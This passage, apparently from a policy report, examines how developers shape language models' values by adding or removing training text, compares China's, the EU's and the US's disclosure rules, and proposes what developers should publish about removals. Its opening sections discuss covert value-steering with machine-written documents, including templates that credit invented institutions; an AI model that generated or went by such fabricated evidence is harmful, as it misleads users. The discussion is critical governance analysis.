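If explanations can steer a model's values this well, a developer who adds them to the training data is doing what the advocates do. The developer may well gain from a chatbot whose views please its customers or regulators, which would make the added text motivated advocacy. A developer can also write far more text than any campaign and place it where it has the most effect. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use any technique for shaping a model's values.

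Machine-written documents can also break rules that a curator would apply to other text. In their templates, Brazilek and Tidmarsh credited randomly chosen institutions with confirming the benefits of concern for animals, and they found such appeals to authority especially effective. A curator who found these documents on the web would have good reason to remove them because they contain invented evidence, even if the cause is worthy.

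Disclosure is a better defence of added text than the argument that ordinary data preparation isn't neutral either, which doesn't make any particular addition fair. A covert campaign works by hiding its source, while a developer knows exactly which documents it added and can publish them. Tice and colleagues released their roughly 11 billion tokens of added text along with the models, so critics can read samples, look for false claims and compare models trained with and without the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also published their documents, and they call for shared standards on disclosing such changes. If a developer publishes its additions and corrects the errors critics find, those additions can meet the same standard as legitimate dissent.

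Disclosure has limits, because few people will read billions of tokens and a chatbot's users won't see the added text beside its answers. The developer should therefore add as little of its own writing as possible. It could start by giving more weight to what employees, unions and independent researchers have already written about secret monitoring. That text has biases too, but the people who wrote it are real and answerable for it. If there is too little of it, the developer could commission signed articles from both sides and use machine-written text only to fill the gaps. The machine-written text should not include invented studies or people.

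The amount of text needed is another reason for restraint. Cutting the vendors' share from 30% to 10% only by adding text would take 2,000 new documents, twice as many as the corpus already has on the subject. Before adding them, the developer should ask whether it would accept 2,000 documents that the vendors had written in the same way.

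## Deciding who may remove text, and what must be disclosed

A developer can publish the text it adds to a corpus, but removed text leaves no trace in the finished corpus, so outsiders depend on what the developer tells them about it. China, the European Union and the United States each have relevant rules, which differ greatly.

| | China's safety standard | EU training summary | US purchasing order |
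|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Generative AI services open to the public | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| Must they remove text? | Yes, though the standard is formally only a recommendation | No | No |
| Is slant forbidden? | No, but some opinions are | No | Yes, if it is deliberate and hidden from users |
| What must they disclose? | Summary information about models and algorithms, to users | Main datasets and most-used websites, to the public | Model documentation, to the buying agency |

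### China

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a ready-made dataset, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the developer must leave out the whole source. The developer repeats the check after collection and then filters everything that remains. Under the suggested assessment method, people read at least 4,000 items, and 96% of the items must be free of such information. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of what it checks must pass.

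The standard lists 29 types of prohibited information. Many of these prohibitions would be uncontroversial elsewhere, such as those on promoting terrorism or invading someone's privacy. But the first group, content that violates "socialist core values", also includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. A claim can harm the national image even if it is true and its author is open about making it, so an accurate, signed report on police abuse could be prohibited.

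The 5% rule then removes other text from the same source. Suppose an exile newspaper has published 1,000 articles and 60 of them, or 6%, count as harming the national image. The developer must also leave out the other 940, including articles on unrelated subjects such as cooking. State media can pass easily, no matter how much the government benefits from what they publish.

The standard also partly protects some minorities by prohibiting text that discriminates by ethnicity, belief or gender. It discourages blanket refusals by saying developers should keep at least 500 test questions that a chatbot ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history. But a model trained on few critics' writings will probably leave out their arguments, and a fluent one-sided answer gives users less warning than a refusal would. Developers must also work to bring answers closer to "mainstream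 perception", which puts any dissenting view at a disadvantage.

ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* notes that the standard is "recommended" and not legally binding. Developers still have reason to follow it, since officials can use it when registering AI services, and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. A note to the English translation says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

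A companion standard is specific to pretraining and fine-tuning data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft in *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. According to CSET, the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text when it published the translation.

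### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes the form they must fill in. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

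Providers must name the large public datasets they used. For text they scraped themselves, they must list the top tenth of web domains by amount of content, though small companies may give a shorter list. The rule requires only disclosure, so providers don't have to remove or balance opinions.

It also reveals little about removal. Providers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but that part of the form expressly excludes "data selection practices". The notice also treats exactly how providers curate data as confidential. The form's closest requirement applies to providers that used only part of a large public dataset, who must indicate their general approach to choosing that part.

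The size figures are too broad to show whether a developer removed text. One of the three bands for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could delete 99.9% of a 10-trillion-token corpus and still report the same band. The list of domains is also incomplete, because a developer that relies on Common Crawl names the archive but not the sites in it. If a site is missing from the list, an outsider can't tell whether the developer removed it, never visited it, or used too little of its text for it to reach the top tenth. Small dissenting sites will often miss that cutoff even if the developer keeps them.

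The summaries could still help dissenters by showing when a model relied heavily on one industry's or government's websites. The risk to dissent comes from the advice to remove illegal content, because a cautious developer may remove lawful text along with it. EU law already keeps some political text out of training data. Tilde, for example, left out Russian state outlets because of EU sanctions.

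Providers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, before enforcement began, none of them from a major provider. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

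Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that anyone can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and that insiders can report one confidentially. A complaint could force a provider to publish a missing summary. It is unlikely to settle whether the provider was right to drop a newspaper from its training data, since the form doesn't cover that decision.

### The United States

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), applies only to government purchases. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A seller can meet this last condition by disclosing documents such as the system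 prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives.

Neither the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* nor the instructions for carrying it out, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), tells developers to remove training text. The instructions require agencies to request an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask about pretraining steps that affect factual accuracy, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. That last question could reveal Chinese political filtering. But the agency doesn't have to publish the answers, and Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the government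 extends them.

The neutrality rule could protect dissenters on any side, since a developer who quietly removed one side's arguments to change a model's answers would seem to break it. However, the only dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. A developer who wants federal contracts may therefore find it safer to remove text about systemic racism than to defend a model's answers on the subject, which would harm dissent even though the order doesn't call for such removal.

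By late 2026, agencies were applying the order in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had proposed a clause based on the order's principles. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, and its coalition partners warned that the principles were technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that large technology companies also had complaints.

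The final clause took effect on 19 October without the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions accurately, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using one at any time. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the order was mandatory and gave them contract language for enforcing it, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

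### What developers disclose

Outside China, these rules leave most decisions about lawful text to developers. Some small teams have been open about selecting text by viewpoint. Tilde named the subjects it dropped from its Russian text, and the Lapa team described its propaganda classifier. The Allen Institute for AI went further by publishing Olmo 3's data and code, which lets outsiders check whether the institute selected text by viewpoint.

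Large commercial developers have generally said less about how they choose text. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to explain how it built the training data, citing competition and safety. That year, Meta said it had left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data partly to avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups. That is a reason to filter less, but it doesn't address whether to remove text because of its viewpoint.

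More recent documents often describe how a model should behave. Gao reports that OpenAI lists testing before release, system cards and its public Model Spec among the foundations of its governance. Anthropic has published its constitution and described training models on documents about it. Readers can learn from these documents which values a developer wants and sometimes which text it added to teach those values, but little about which text it removed.

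A general statement such as "we filter harmful content" leaves out the cut-off for removal, how much text was lost on each subject, and who approved the decision. A promise not to select by viewpoint, even if truthful, covers only the developer's intentions, not accidental losses like those from C4's word list. A useful statement would report a filter's purpose and its effects on each side of a dispute.

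### Who should decide?

Developers are the obvious candidates to decide what to remove because they have the data and can test a filter before using it. If each company decides for itself, one company's mistake affects only its own models, and users can switch to another company's. But that safeguard fails if a few companies serve most users, or if many companies rely on the same datasets and classifiers. Developers also have their own interests. A company that sells both chatbots and workplace-monitoring software, for example, would be deciding whether criticism of the monitoring software belongs in its training data.

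An elected government has a mandate that companies lack, and it can require every developer to follow the same rule and open its records. But governments are often parties to the dispute. China's government produces a great deal of text that ends up in training corpora, and its standard excludes critics' text much more readily than its own. In a democracy, the next administration also inherits the power to decide which ideas count as dogma, and its supporters may have opposed the previous administration's choices.

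People affected by a norm should be consulted because they can often recognise testimony or slang that a developer would misread, and they are harmed when a model gets the norm wrong. But they rarely agree with each other. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may want a forum's posts removed, while a current member wants them kept. Rules on secret recording affect both employees and a shop owner who suspects theft. Organisations that offer to speak for a community may also have written much of its advocacy. It makes more sense to give affected people a role in reviewing decisions and a right to appeal than to give any one group a veto.

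The last option is for nobody to remove lawful text because of the view it expresses. This is the best protection against someone using a filter to favor their own side, because no one decides which opinions are acceptable. But "lawful" means different things in different countries. A developer that obeyed every country's speech laws would have to remove Russian criticism of the war in Ukraine. The rule would also do nothing about 500 articles that one sponsor had secretly paid for, and ordinary quality filters would still change each side's share of the text.

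These objections suggest dividing the work. Legislators can set the outer limits and require disclosure without deciding which lawful opinions are dogma. Within those limits, developers can act on faults that others could verify, such as a concealed sponsor or invented evidence. People from both sides of the dispute can review samples and hear appeals. For this arrangement to work, outsiders must be able to see what the developer did.

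### What an outsider would need to see

A model counts as "fully open" under the GSA clause only if its architecture, weights, datasets and code, including the code for processing data, are all available for public inspection, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Even this much disclosure may not be enough to check a removal, because the finished datasets don't contain the documents that the developer removed. An outsider could recover them by rerunning the filter, but would need the original crawl, the classifier's weights and the exact cut-offs.

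To make a removal decision checkable, a developer would have to publish:

1. **The reason.** State the norm in dispute and the fault that justified removal. Name who approved the decision, which governments or customers asked for it, and what each stood to gain.
2. **The filter.** Release the lists of websites and words, the classifier, the cut-offs and the order in which the steps ran.
3. **The removed documents.** Identify the original crawl and list the address of every document removed, with the reason for each.
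4. **Counts for each side of the dispute.** A total can hide a large loss. If a subject makes up 0.1% of a corpus and the filter removes 60% of it, the whole corpus shrinks by only 0.06%.
5. **A random sample of removals.** Include the reviewers' labels and disagreements, as well as the results of the test that the developer ran before using the filter. If 40 of 400 randomly chosen removals were mistakes, the error rate is about 10%, give or take three percentage points.
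6. **The effect on models.** Release small models trained with and without the removed text, along with the questions used to compare them.
7. **Appeals and corrections.** Let publishers ask whether the filter removed their pages, and keep a public record of the mistakes found. The European Commission already recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular site. Developers could answer questions about removals in the same way.

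Some of this information can't safely be made public. The removed text may be illegal or contain personal data, and campaigners could study a published filter to learn how to evade it. An entry that wrongly says a newspaper has a hidden sponsor could damage the newspaper. In such cases the developer could give the full records to an independent auditor, publish the counts, and let publishers respond before it names them.

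The auditor would also need to know that nobody had edited the list of removals afterwards. When training begins, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one entry would almost certainly change the code, so the auditor can recalculate it later to confirm that the list is the original. A matching code doesn't prove that the original list was complete. To test that, the auditor would rerun the filter on a random part of the crawl, compare the results with the list, and check that the documents the filter kept were in the training data.
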